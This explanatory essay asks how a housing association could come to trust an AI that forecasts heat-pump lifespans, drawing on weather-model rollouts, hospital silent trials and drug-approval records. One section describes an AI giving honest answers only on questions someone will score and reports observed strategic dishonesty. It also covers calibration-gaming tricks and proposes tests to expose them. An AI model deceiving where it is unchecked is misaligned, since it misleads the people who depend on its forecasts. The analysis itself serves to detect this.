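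An AI that predicts one thing well can fail at a closely related one, as hurricane forecasts show. In 2025 an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) predicted the paths of storms better than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. But it had no skill at predicting how strong the same storms would be, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, found that it underestimated wind speed by almost 29 knots on average. They trained a second model to correct this, which cut the bias to about 2 knots on storms it had not seen. ECMWF plans to run the correction in real time and have specialist forecasters evaluate it.

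This rule limits only what the association relies on. During a shadow run, the association can and should test the AI on every subject and horizon at once, because an AI could do well on boilers at three years and on heat pumps at six months but badly on heat pumps at three years.

Raising the stakes carries risks, even though it looks like the safest of the three changes because the questions stay the same. A bigger purchase gives a vendor more reason to want a particular answer, and some predictors may behave differently once people rely on them (see "How a predictor can earn trust it does not deserve").

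### How many homes to risk

For the third stage the association needs a number of homes. It can get one by dividing the expected loss it is willing to bear by the expected loss per home:

homes = tolerable expected loss / ((1 − trust) × loss per home)

Suppose the board will accept an expected loss of £500,000. It assumes a loss of £5,000 per home if a design flaw forces it to replace every new pump. This is deliberately harsher than the earlier assumption of £10 million in extra repairs, or £2,500 per home. At 47% trust, the expected loss is 0.53 × £5,000 = £2,650 per home, so the limit is 188 homes. At 80% trust, the expected loss is £1,000 per home, so the limit is 500 homes.

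The formula simplifies by treating distrust as the chance of loss. The pump could last even if the AI is a bad forecaster, and it could fail even if the AI is a good one. A fuller calculation uses the AI's 20% estimate of failure if the AI is good and the engineers' 40% estimate if it isn't. At 47% trust, the chance of loss is then 0.47 × 20% + 0.53 × 40%, or about 31%.

| Long-range trust | Homes, if distrust is the chance of loss | Homes, by the fuller calculation |
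|---|---|---|
| 24% | 131 | 284 |
| 47% | 188 | 326 |
| 50% | 200 | 333 |
| 80% | 500 | 416 |
| 95% | 2,000 | 476 |

The simple formula gives a lower limit than the fuller calculation until trust reaches 75%, after which its limit is too high. The limit never exceeds 500 homes under the fuller calculation, because even complete trust in the AI leaves a 20% chance of loss. The association can use the lower figure in each row.

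Success on short-range questions alone can't raise the limit above 200 homes, because it can't raise trust in the AI's long-range predictions above 50% under the assumptions in "Updating trust by Bayes' rule as outcomes arrive".

The limit has to cover all the new pumps in place, not each year's batch. If the association fitted 188 a year for four years at the same level of trust, it would have 752 homes at risk and an expected loss of about £2 million. The loss from a single year's batch could also be higher than expected. Replacing all 188 pumps would cost £940,000, so the board should check that it could pay that too.

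Caution also costs money. Of the 1,000 homes in the first year's programme, 812 would get the older pump. If the AI's 80% forecast is right, the new pump has an expected gain of £250 per home, so the association would give up about £203,000 in expected gains.

### What a small batch can reveal

The 188 homes are useful mainly because the association can learn from them before the next batch. At a combined forecast of 69.4%, fitting them with the new pump instead of the older model has an expected cost of less than £3,000, which is a low price for a year of evidence.

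Counting breakdowns won't provide much of that evidence. If a tenth of the 188 pumps are going to fail at a steady pace over 12 years, the association should expect between one and two failures in the first year. If a quarter are going to fail, it should expect between four and five. If the association scales down its earlier rule of 30 failures per 1,000 and stops at six, a group in which a quarter of the pumps are going to fail would trigger the rule in the first year less than a third of the time.

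The association could measure wear in every pump, though, whether or not it breaks down, by checking how much more electricity it needs after a year to deliver the same heat. Suppose electricity use rises by 1% a year in models that last and by 2% in models that don't, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across homes. The average over 188 homes then has a standard error of 4/√188, or about 0.3 points, so the 1-point gap between the two kinds of model would be more than three standard errors.

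Real models won't divide so neatly. The association has to check how well early wear predicted later failures in older pumps. Suppose 80% of the older models that met the 12-year standard showed low wear in their first year, as did 40% of those that missed it. If a new model starts with a 70% chance of meeting the standard, low first-year wear raises that chance to 82% and high wear lowers it to 44%.

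At 82% the new pump has an expected gain of £309 per home, and at 44% the association would go back to the older one. The chance of a low reading is 68%, so having the reading before the next purchase is worth 0.68 × £309, or £210 per home, which is £630,000 over the remaining 3,000 homes. This is more than the £375,000 the association could gain by learning whether to believe the AI or the engineers, because wear is evidence about the pump itself.

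The association can gain that value only if it fits the pumps in batches and the board then raises the exposure limit. Fitting pumps in 1,000 more homes after a low reading would bring the number at risk to 1,188, with an expected loss of just over £1 million at £5,000 each. This is possible under the formula, but the board would have to vote openly to double the loss it is willing to bear.

If the installers pick the 188 homes with the softest water and the most careful tenants, the wear readings will overstate how well the next batch will do. Choosing the homes at random avoids this.

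### Weather models that run beside the old ones

Weather services have publicly moved AI through stages like these. ECMWF began running its AI model, the AIFS, four times a day in October 2023 (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025, *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*). After about 16 months and some 2,000 forecasts, it made the model operational on 25 February 2025, alongside its physics-based model (ECMWF, 2025). A version that produces 51 forecasts at a time, to show the range of possible weather, followed on 1 July.

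The long trial missed a fault in the operational model, which predicted rain day after day at certain fixed points, including one in the English Fens, under clear skies and high pressure. The false rain was usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* attributes the fault to the weight given to soil moisture in training, and ECMWF then cut that weight by a factor of 100. Soil moisture was new in the operational model, so the earlier version's record could not have revealed the problem. ECMWF installed the repaired version on 31 July 2025 (Moldovan and colleagues give 27 August).

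In May 2026 ECMWF faced the opposite problem. Its AI, the AIFS, had not changed, but the AI's inputs were about to. An upgrade to the physics-based system altered the estimate of current weather from which the AIFS starts. Tests showed that this made the AI's forecasts worse, so Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) retrained it on five months of the new data, as they describe in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*. The retrained AI did better on the new inputs than the old AI would have, but the new pair of systems still scored up to 30% worse than the old pair on Arctic temperatures near the ground when each system's own starting data was treated as the truth. For the association, a new format for maintenance logs should trigger fresh tests, just as a new model version does.

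ECMWF's public list of known faults is also a good model for the association's records. It describes each fault, gives the cause when known, and keeps old entries in grey for anyone studying past forecasts.

The US National Hurricane Center has been more cautious about the last stage, and people still issue its forecasts. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* describes how the center tested AI models before using them in any operational decision, then let forecasters consult them alongside their other tools. Operational use began in late June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. In 2026 the center added Google DeepMind's model to some of the multi-model averages its forecasters consult.

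*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares DeepMind's model with the official forecasts for the 2025 season. The table shows the average error in storm position, in nautical miles.

| Region and lead time | Official forecast | DeepMind | Forecasts compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 170 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 103 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 59 |
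| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 27.3 | 27.5 | 157 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 52.6 | 45.3 | 87 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 111.9 | 87.3 | 49 |

The samples are smaller than they look, because the center issues a new forecast every six hours and many forecasts cover the same storm. The Atlantic comparison covers at most 11 named storms. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts of storm strength were better at every lead time.

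The AI's lead on storm paths grew in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, up to 6 September, the AI's five-day errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official ones. But its forecasts change more from one run to the next. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, DeepMind's model had the smallest errors overall, but its predicted path swung back and forth while the official one moved steadily east. The center gives up some accuracy for steadiness because officials can't order and cancel an evacuation every six hours. A housing association that signs year-long contracts has a similar reason to have people review the AI's latest number before acting on it.

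ECMWF could score each of its test forecasts within about two weeks, and the hurricane center could score its own within five days. If an AI began making 12-year forecasts in October 2023, the first could not be scored until October 2035. The weather services also kept a strong alternative running the whole time, whereas an association that stopped asking its engineers would have nothing to compare the AI with.

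### Silent trials in hospitals

Hospitals call a shadow run a silent trial. The AI makes predictions about real patients as they arrive, but the clinicians treating them don't see the predictions.

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model that used ultrasound scans to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a kidney needing surgery above one that doesn't, was 0.90 on scans held back from the original data. In a silent trial from August to December 2020, on 523 kidneys from 150 new patients, the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. At the chosen threshold, the model marked every kidney as needing surgery.

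The new patients were younger, and more of them had an obstructed right kidney, but adjusting for age and kidney side barely helped. The main cause was that the original scans were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new scans as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. After retraining, it reached 0.91 in a second silent trial of 711 kidneys.

A shadow run can catch this kind of fault however long the forecast horizon, because an AI that misreads its inputs often gives absurd answers straight away. If the AI gave every pump model the same 12-year forecast after the association changed its maintenance software, the engineers could suspect a data problem immediately, without waiting until 2038.

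A silent trial can't show whether sensible-looking predictions are right until outcomes arrive. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that covered 1,052 admissions between January and June 2024. The model predicted how long each child would stay, so the hospital could score each prediction soon after the child went home. For slower outcomes, *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome that is correlated with the one of interest.

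*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covered 75 studies and found that few checked the AI's output against what was clinically true. There are no clear guidelines for silent trials, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes huge differences in how hospitals run them. A silent trial that tests only whether the software works provides no evidence for moving to the next stage.

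### Drugs approved on early signs

Accelerated drug approval is closer to the association's problem, because the regulator acts on an early sign and learns about the important outcome years later. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved some drugs for serious diseases based on a marker, such as how many patients' tumours shrink, that it considers reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The manufacturer must then run trials to confirm that benefit.

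By the end of 2021, later studies had confirmed a benefit for 139 of these approvals, or 50%, after a median of 3.2 years. Another 32 (12%) had been withdrawn, according to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*. The remaining 38% or so were unresolved.

Of the approvals that had been settled, 81% were confirmed, but this figure makes the early markers look better than they are. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* studied 102 cancer approvals that the FDA eventually confirmed, and found that drugs that initially showed a low benefit or raised safety concerns took longer to confirm. The first results therefore come disproportionately from the best drugs. Some confirmations are also weaker than they sound. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* notes the concern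 that confirmatory trials often measure another early marker instead of whether patients live longer or better. The association would make the same mistake if it used a good wear reading after two years to confirm one taken after one year.

The FDA's failures took much longer to resolve than its successes. Among drugs that were later withdrawn, the median time to withdrawal was 10.4 years for those approved between 1992 and 2001 and 9.7 years for those approved in the following decade.

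Cancer drugs are withdrawn more often. Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit*, count 15 withdrawals (23%) among 66 cancer uses approved this way between 2009 and 2022. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* covers 23 US cancer approvals that were based on trials with no comparison group and had been withdrawn by August 2025. These approvals lasted five years on average, and the longest lasted just over ten. Of 67 cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation in the United States, 18 had passed the deadline for their trials.

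Under FDA guidance dating from 2014, the confirmatory trial should be under way at approval, or the agency and the manufacturer should have agreed on its final design. The association can copy this by arranging the wear measurements and any endurance test before it fits the first pump.

Drug regulators can require a controlled trial that usually produces results within a few years, and their record of roughly 280 approvals shows how often an early sign is later confirmed. Nobody has either advantage when judging a ten-year forecaster. The association can order an endurance test on the pump, but it can't order a quick trial of the AI's 12-year judgement, and it has no record of similar AI forecasts that have resolved.

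### When a trial becomes permanent

A critic could argue that the AI's role will only ever widen. Once its forecasts are part of the budget process, removing them takes work, and nobody wants to admit that the trial failed. The engineers may lose practice or leave, so the association has no one to go back to. The FDA's ten-year withdrawals show that reversal can be slow even with a regulator in charge. There is little evidence that users of AI are better at withdrawing it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found limited direct evidence of how health organisations monitor, adapt and retire AI models in practice.

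The usual answer is an expiry date, but the 18 overdue cancer drugs show that a deadline alone isn't enough. When a manufacturer misses its deadline, the approval continues until somebody acts to end it. The association should reverse this, so that permission to use the AI ends unless somebody acts to renew it. The board might adopt these rules before the first pump goes in:

- Permission to fit new pumps on the AI's advice lapses after 12 months unless the board renews it on evidence it didn't have the year before.
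- Fitting stops if average electricity use for the same heat rises by more than 1.5% in the first year, or if six of the 188 pumps fail.
- The AI returns to a shadow run whenever the vendor changes the model or the association changes the data it supplies, until it has passed a fixed set of tests.
- It drops back one stage if the running bet against its 80% forecasts turns £1 into £20.
- Someone who didn't propose the purchase decides whether a rule has been broken.

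With the wear figures above, a model that wears at the normal 1% a year has about a 4% chance of crossing the 1.5% line by luck, and one that wears at 2% has about the same chance of staying under it. The board can move the line if it thinks one of these mistakes is worse, as long as it does so before the readings arrive.

These rules work only if the association can still manage without the AI. Every year, the association could have the engineers forecast a random tenth of the questions without the AI. This would keep them in practice and show whether they do better or worse than the AI.

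Renewal can still become a formality. A board that has approved the AI three times will probably approve it a fourth, and weak evidence can satisfy a rule that requires new evidence. Recording the level of trust at each renewal makes this easier to spot, because the record would show no justification for a role that grows every year while long-range trust stays at 47%.

No rule can undo the installations the association has already made. If it withdraws its trust in 2028, it will still have to maintain or replace the 188 pumps. The expiry date limits how many more homes get pumps, while the exposure limit has to be low enough that the association can cope with those already installed.

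## How a predictor can earn trust it does not deserve

The board's withdrawal rules apply after bad results or known changes in the AI, so they offer little protection if the AI's record looks good for reasons unrelated to its ability to forecast pump failures over 12 years.

### Passing a test without knowledge

The easiest test to fool compares a forecaster's average forecast with how often events happen. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a method for passing it that requires no knowledge of the subject. The forecaster starts with 50%, then says 100% whenever past forecasts have been too low on average and 0% whenever they have been too high. In practice, the forecaster says 100% after an event that happened and 0% after one that didn't. After 100 coin tosses, the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the observed frequency,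 but the Brier score is about 0.5, twice as bad as a constant 50% forecast would get.

A calibration test is stricter because it checks each stated probability separately, but a forecaster who knows nothing can pass that too. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who controls the weather. The opponent can make a forecaster who never randomises fail the test by making it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. But a forecaster who can choose between forecasts at random can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies.

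Foster and Hart (2021) give a simple way to do the randomising in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*. Suppose a forecaster has said 60% on 20 days, 15 of them wet, and 70% on another 20 days, 13 of them wet. That is three wet days too many at 60% and one too few at 70%. The forecaster picks tomorrow's forecast at random, with a one-quarter chance of saying 60% and a three-quarters chance of saying 70%. Rain would worsen the record at 60% or improve it at 70%, and a dry day would do the opposite. With these odds, the expected harm and benefit almost cancel whether or not it rains. If forecasts go up in steps of 10 points, a variant of this method brings the average calibration error down to 5 points in the long run. Foster and Hart call it "backcasting" because each forecast repairs the past record without predicting anything.

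The recipe needs constant feedback, so the association can block it by collecting all 300 audit forecasts before the first question resolves. The association should also check the Brier score, as Foster and Hart recommend, because no recipe can guarantee a low score.

Better tests don't remove the problem entirely. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) describes a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about any test that reaches a verdict in a finite time and rarely fails a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. For every such test, some randomised strategy lets an ignorant forecaster pass just as reliably. Suppose an opponent chose the weather and had to reveal the plan first. The forecaster could state the probabilities that the plan implies, and would rarely fail because those probabilities would be true. A standard theorem of game theory then implies that one randomised strategy works against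 every plan, even if the opponent reveals nothing.

Olszewski and Sandroni extend this to records of any length, if the test uses only the expert's actual forecasts and the outcomes. Tests that avoid the problem also use what the expert would have forecast if events had gone differently. An association could ask an AI for such forecasts, one for a mild winter and one for a harsh one. But the known tests are mostly theoretical, and Foster and Vohra note that one of them can take an extremely long time to catch an ignorant forecaster.

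*Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) describes a test that an ignorant forecaster can almost always pass. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible patterns of answers, and a benchmark treats them all as equally likely. A forecaster passes by giving the pattern that occurs a higher probability than the benchmark does. An ignorant forecaster can pick one pattern at random, rule it out and share its probability among the rest, so that each of them gets slightly more than the benchmark gives it. The forecaster then fails only if the excluded pattern occurs, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024.

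The trick beats the benchmark by only a tenth of a percent. If the association requires a predictor to assign the actual outcomes 20 times the probability the benchmark did, as in the £20 bet described earlier, no strategy can guarantee a pass, because nobody has more than a one-in-20 chance of passing when the benchmark is right. Sandroni's theorem doesn't apply, because a true expert also fails this test whenever the benchmark is right. The association can accept that, since an expert who only matches the base rate adds nothing.

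Pomatto shows that limits on how events can behave may also make a test reliable. If everyone agrees that each pump has the same fixed chance of failing in its first year, a forecaster has to name that chance, and the results from 1,000 pumps will show whether it was right. Without such an agreement, the forecaster can keep changing its forecast to offset its earlier errors.

Comparing rival experts also helps. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) proves that a simple test can identify which of two experts knows the true probabilities. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) adds that the test may fail if the uninformed expert's forecasts are close to the informed one's. But Foster and Vohra point out that if neither expert knows the truth, both can pass a comparative test with false forecasts. An AI that beats the engineers may therefore still be wrong about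 the pump.

The association can also check the AI's record by grouping the questions according to the engineers' forecasts, an idea that Feinberg and Stewart call cross-calibration. Suppose the AI gives 80% on 50 questions and 40 of the events happen, so its record looks perfect. The engineers give 60% on 25 of those questions, and 16 of those events happen. They give 95% on the other 25, and 24 happen. The engineers can tell apart cases that the AI treats as the same.

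Another reply is that cheating can take too much computing power. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, designed a quick test in which the outcomes can encode a number followed by its prime factors. An ignorant forecaster would have to factor large numbers to be sure of passing. Factoring them is so hard that many encryption systems rely on the difficulty, so a universal method of cheating is impractical. This doesn't help the association much, though, because pump failures don't encode prime factors and an ignorant forecaster can pass a calibration test with almost no computing.

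### Behaving well only where someone keeps score

A capable AI could give its best estimate on questions that resolve soon and something else on the rest. Its developers could cause this by accident, because training rewards answers that their checks accept. As long as the checks are correct, an AI that reports what it expects to happen gives the same answers as one that reports whatever the checks will accept, but their answers can differ once nobody can check them.

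*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that answers questions about the weather from readings of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers can check its answers about those readings but have no measurements of sunshine. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an AI that honestly reports its beliefs about facts the developers can't check, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't show that dishonest systems are common. The association faces the same problem because it can't yet check a prediction about the failure rate in 2038.

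*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that researchers have observed strategic dishonesty in recent leading AI systems, although these systems now make fewer accidental false statements. It defines dishonesty as asserting something contrary to what the system internally "believes".

Good short-run scores can't rule out dishonesty on long-range questions. Suppose the association splits its 20% prior that the AI is good into 19% that it tries on every question and 1% that it tries only on questions someone will score. The table shows how these probabilities change after the AI gives 20 events an 80% chance each and 16 of them happen.

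| Claim about the AI | Before the results | After the results |
|---|---|---|
| Good, and tries on every question | 19% | 87.6% |
| Good, but tries only on scored questions | 1% | 4.6% |
| Bad | 80% | 7.8% |

The good results make the strategic AI more likely, because they make the bad AI less likely and fit both kinds of good AI equally well. The odds between the two good kinds stay at 19 to 1, however many short-range questions the association asks.

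To learn more, the association needs questions that it can check but that look uncheckable to the AI. For example, a manufacturer might have finished a 12-year endurance test on an older pump without publishing the results. The association could ask the AI for a forecast without mentioning the test, then compare the forecast with the result. It could also ask a long-range question in fresh sessions, telling the AI in half of them that someone will score the answer soon. A large gap between the two average forecasts would be a warning that the AI answers differently when it expects to be scored soon. A small gap would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a strategic system might recognise the experiment.

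The theorem does not rule out methods that look inside the model. According to the Singapore document, these can sometimes suggest what a system treats as true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a different design, Scientist AI, which separates established facts ("this pump failed") from claims ("the maker says this pump lasts") and estimates whether each claim is true rather than just imitating what people say. The paper argues that with enough computation, confident but badly wrong probabilities would become vanishingly rare. But Friedl and colleagues say their results apply to Scientist AI too, and a customer who rents a system cannot tell whether it has had enough computation.

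### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can come true because people believed it. Arun imagines several AI laboratories asking a forecasting system whether their competitors will stay cautious over the next six months. It predicts that most will speed up. Each laboratory decides that slowing down alone is too risky, so they all speed up, and the forecast is accurate mainly because they read it.

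The association could produce a misleading record in the same way. Suppose it asks the AI whether the engineers will replace each of 200 old pumps this winter. The AI has no useful information and gives a random half of them an 80% chance and the rest 30%. Without intervention, 30% of each group would break down and need replacing. Because of the warnings, the engineers replace 70 of the 80% group as a precaution, and nine of the remaining 30 break down.

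| AI's forecast | Pumps | Would have needed replacing | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 30 | 79 |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 30 |

The AI now looks well calibrated and seems to distinguish good pumps from bad ones. Its Brier score is 0.19, but it would have been 0.34 if nobody had acted on the forecasts.

Asking whether each pump will break down, instead of whether the engineers will replace it, creates the opposite problem. Suppose the AI's warnings are correct and 80 of the 100 pumps would break down if left in place. If the engineers replace 70 in advance, only about 24 break down. The AI's Brier score on those pumps is then about 0.50, which is worse than the 0.16 it would have received if everyone had ignored its useful warnings.

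Calibration can't reveal this influence. Foster and Hart show that a forecaster can stay calibrated even when people see each forecast before they act, if the scoring smoothly pools nearly equal forecasts.

A better check is to hide some forecasts from the engineers. If the association had sealed 20 of the 80% forecasts at random, the engineers would have replaced about six of those pumps rather than 16, and the AI's lack of knowledge would have been obvious. When a forecast is too important to hide, the association can ask for one that assumes a precautionary repair and another that assumes none. Arun mentions more ambitious remedies, such as asking the AI to forecast what would happen if nobody used its forecasts, or building a model that ignores its own influence, but says that these have their own problems.

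### Picking the winner

Suppose 100 vendors sell forecasting systems and none has any skill. If each takes a test that an unskilled forecaster passes 5% of the time, about five will pass. An association that hears only from the winners will see impressive evidence from every one of them. (Dominus's correction for testing 527 ForecastBench entries guards against the same mistake.)

Even when some systems are skilled, a system that passes the test may only have been lucky. If ten of the 100 systems are skilled and the test detects skill 80% of the time, about eight skilled systems pass, along with four or five lucky ones. If only two are skilled, about three-quarters of the systems that pass are lucky.

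The association could make the test stricter, so that an unskilled forecaster passes only 0.05% of the time, but with the same number of questions, the chance of detecting a skilled system would fall from 80% to about 21%. Retesting the winners on new questions works better. In the market with ten skilled systems, about six of them would pass both tests, along with an expected 0.2 unskilled ones.

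Even if 100 systems are equally good, the top scorer will appear about 2.5 standard errors better than it is. If the standard error of a Brier score is 0.02, the winner will appear better by 0.05. The association should expect a winner's score to get worse on new questions, and it should ask the vendor how many versions it tried before choosing the one on sale.

Forecasters who ignore rare disasters can also look accurate until one happens. Foster and Vohra describe fund managers who use derivatives to look successful for long periods while hiding the risk of large losses. An AI could build a good record similarly. Suppose a pump model has a 5% chance each year of revealing a serious design flaw, and the AI always puts it at 0.1%. There is a 77% chance that no flaw appears over five years, and the AI would then score better than someone who correctly said 5%. The association can expose this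 sooner by asking about many unrelated products. If 100 products each carry the same 5% risk, it should expect about five flaws a year.

### When the predictor or the world changes

A good record can also come from a system or a situation that no longer exists. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose old forecasting model was badly calibrated, so the purchasing team had learned to order more than it forecast. The retailer then switched to a much more accurate and better calibrated model, and lost money until the team stopped making the old adjustment. If a vendor fixed the AI's overconfidence without telling the association, the association would keep cutting 80% forecasts to 72% for no reason.

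Asking a predictor the same 50 unresolved questions every month can reveal a silent update. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the typical difference between one month's answers and the next will be about 7 points. If that difference rises to 15 points in a month without major news, the vendor has probably changed something.

Zhang and Stadie's tests showed that a model's knowledge can go out of date even if the model stays the same. An AI trained on compressor data in 2025 may have little information about a refrigerant that manufacturers adopt in 2028. Search helps if the AI finds the right documents and recognises that its older information no longer applies.

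Averages can hide this decline. Suppose the AI gives each of 100 events an 80% chance, and 45 of the first 50 happen, then 35 of the next 50. Overall, 80% happen, but the rate falls from 90% to 70%, a difference of 2.5 standard errors. The association should plot results by date as well as by stated probability.

The AI may also face conditions that the audit didn't cover. In Friedl and colleagues' weather example, a wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". A capable AI that learns of the fault stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from the other instruments. The association can run a similar test by giving the AI a maintenance log from a landlord whose fault sensors had stopped working, and a note about the problem. If the AI still treats the missing faults as evidence of reliability, its good record on clean logs is no reason to trust it when the association's own sensors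 fail.

### When people stop providing a check

Averaging the AI's and the engineers' forecasts equally is a hedge only while the engineers form their own views. Suppose they begin to consult the AI privately and move from 60% to 70%. The average rises from 70% to 75%, and the expected gain from buying the new pump for every home rises from zero to £500,000, although nobody has learned anything about the pump. The association still believes it gives the AI half the weight, but the AI's actual weight is now three-quarters. The board might take the smaller disagreement as confirmation.

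Outside experts may not restore independence. De Neufville writes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If the association hires a panel of forecasters, it should ask which AI systems they used.

Experiments haven't settled how serious this drift is. The chatbot trial found no consistent sign of it, but each person answered only six questions, so the trial can't show what happens to three engineers who consult the same system every week for years. In Ming's pilot, people who mostly adopted the AI's answer were more accurate than people without AI. This suggests that drift could be hard to prevent, because copying a good AI improves a person's own score.

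Copying the AI can still make the combined forecast worse. In the earlier example with uncorrelated errors, the AI's typical error was 3 percentage points, the engineers' was 4 and the equal average's was 2.5. If the engineers copy the AI, their own error falls from 4 points to 3, but the average's error rises from 2.5 to 3. The association should therefore judge the engineers by how much they improve the average rather than by their individual accuracy.

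Tracking the gap between the AI's forecasts and the engineers' first private answers can reveal drift. If the gap shrinks but their average gets no more accurate, the engineers are probably copying the AI. Growing overlap between the sources that the AI and the engineers list is another sign.

Overreliance can also weaken the engineers' review of the AI's work. People who check a system that is nearly always right get little practice at finding mistakes. The association can measure this by adding ten faulty forecasts to each quarter's batch and removing them before anyone makes a decision. One might confuse 2% a year with 2% over 12 years. If the engineers catch nine of the ten at first but only five a few years later, they miss five times as many errors as before, even if the AI hasn't changed.
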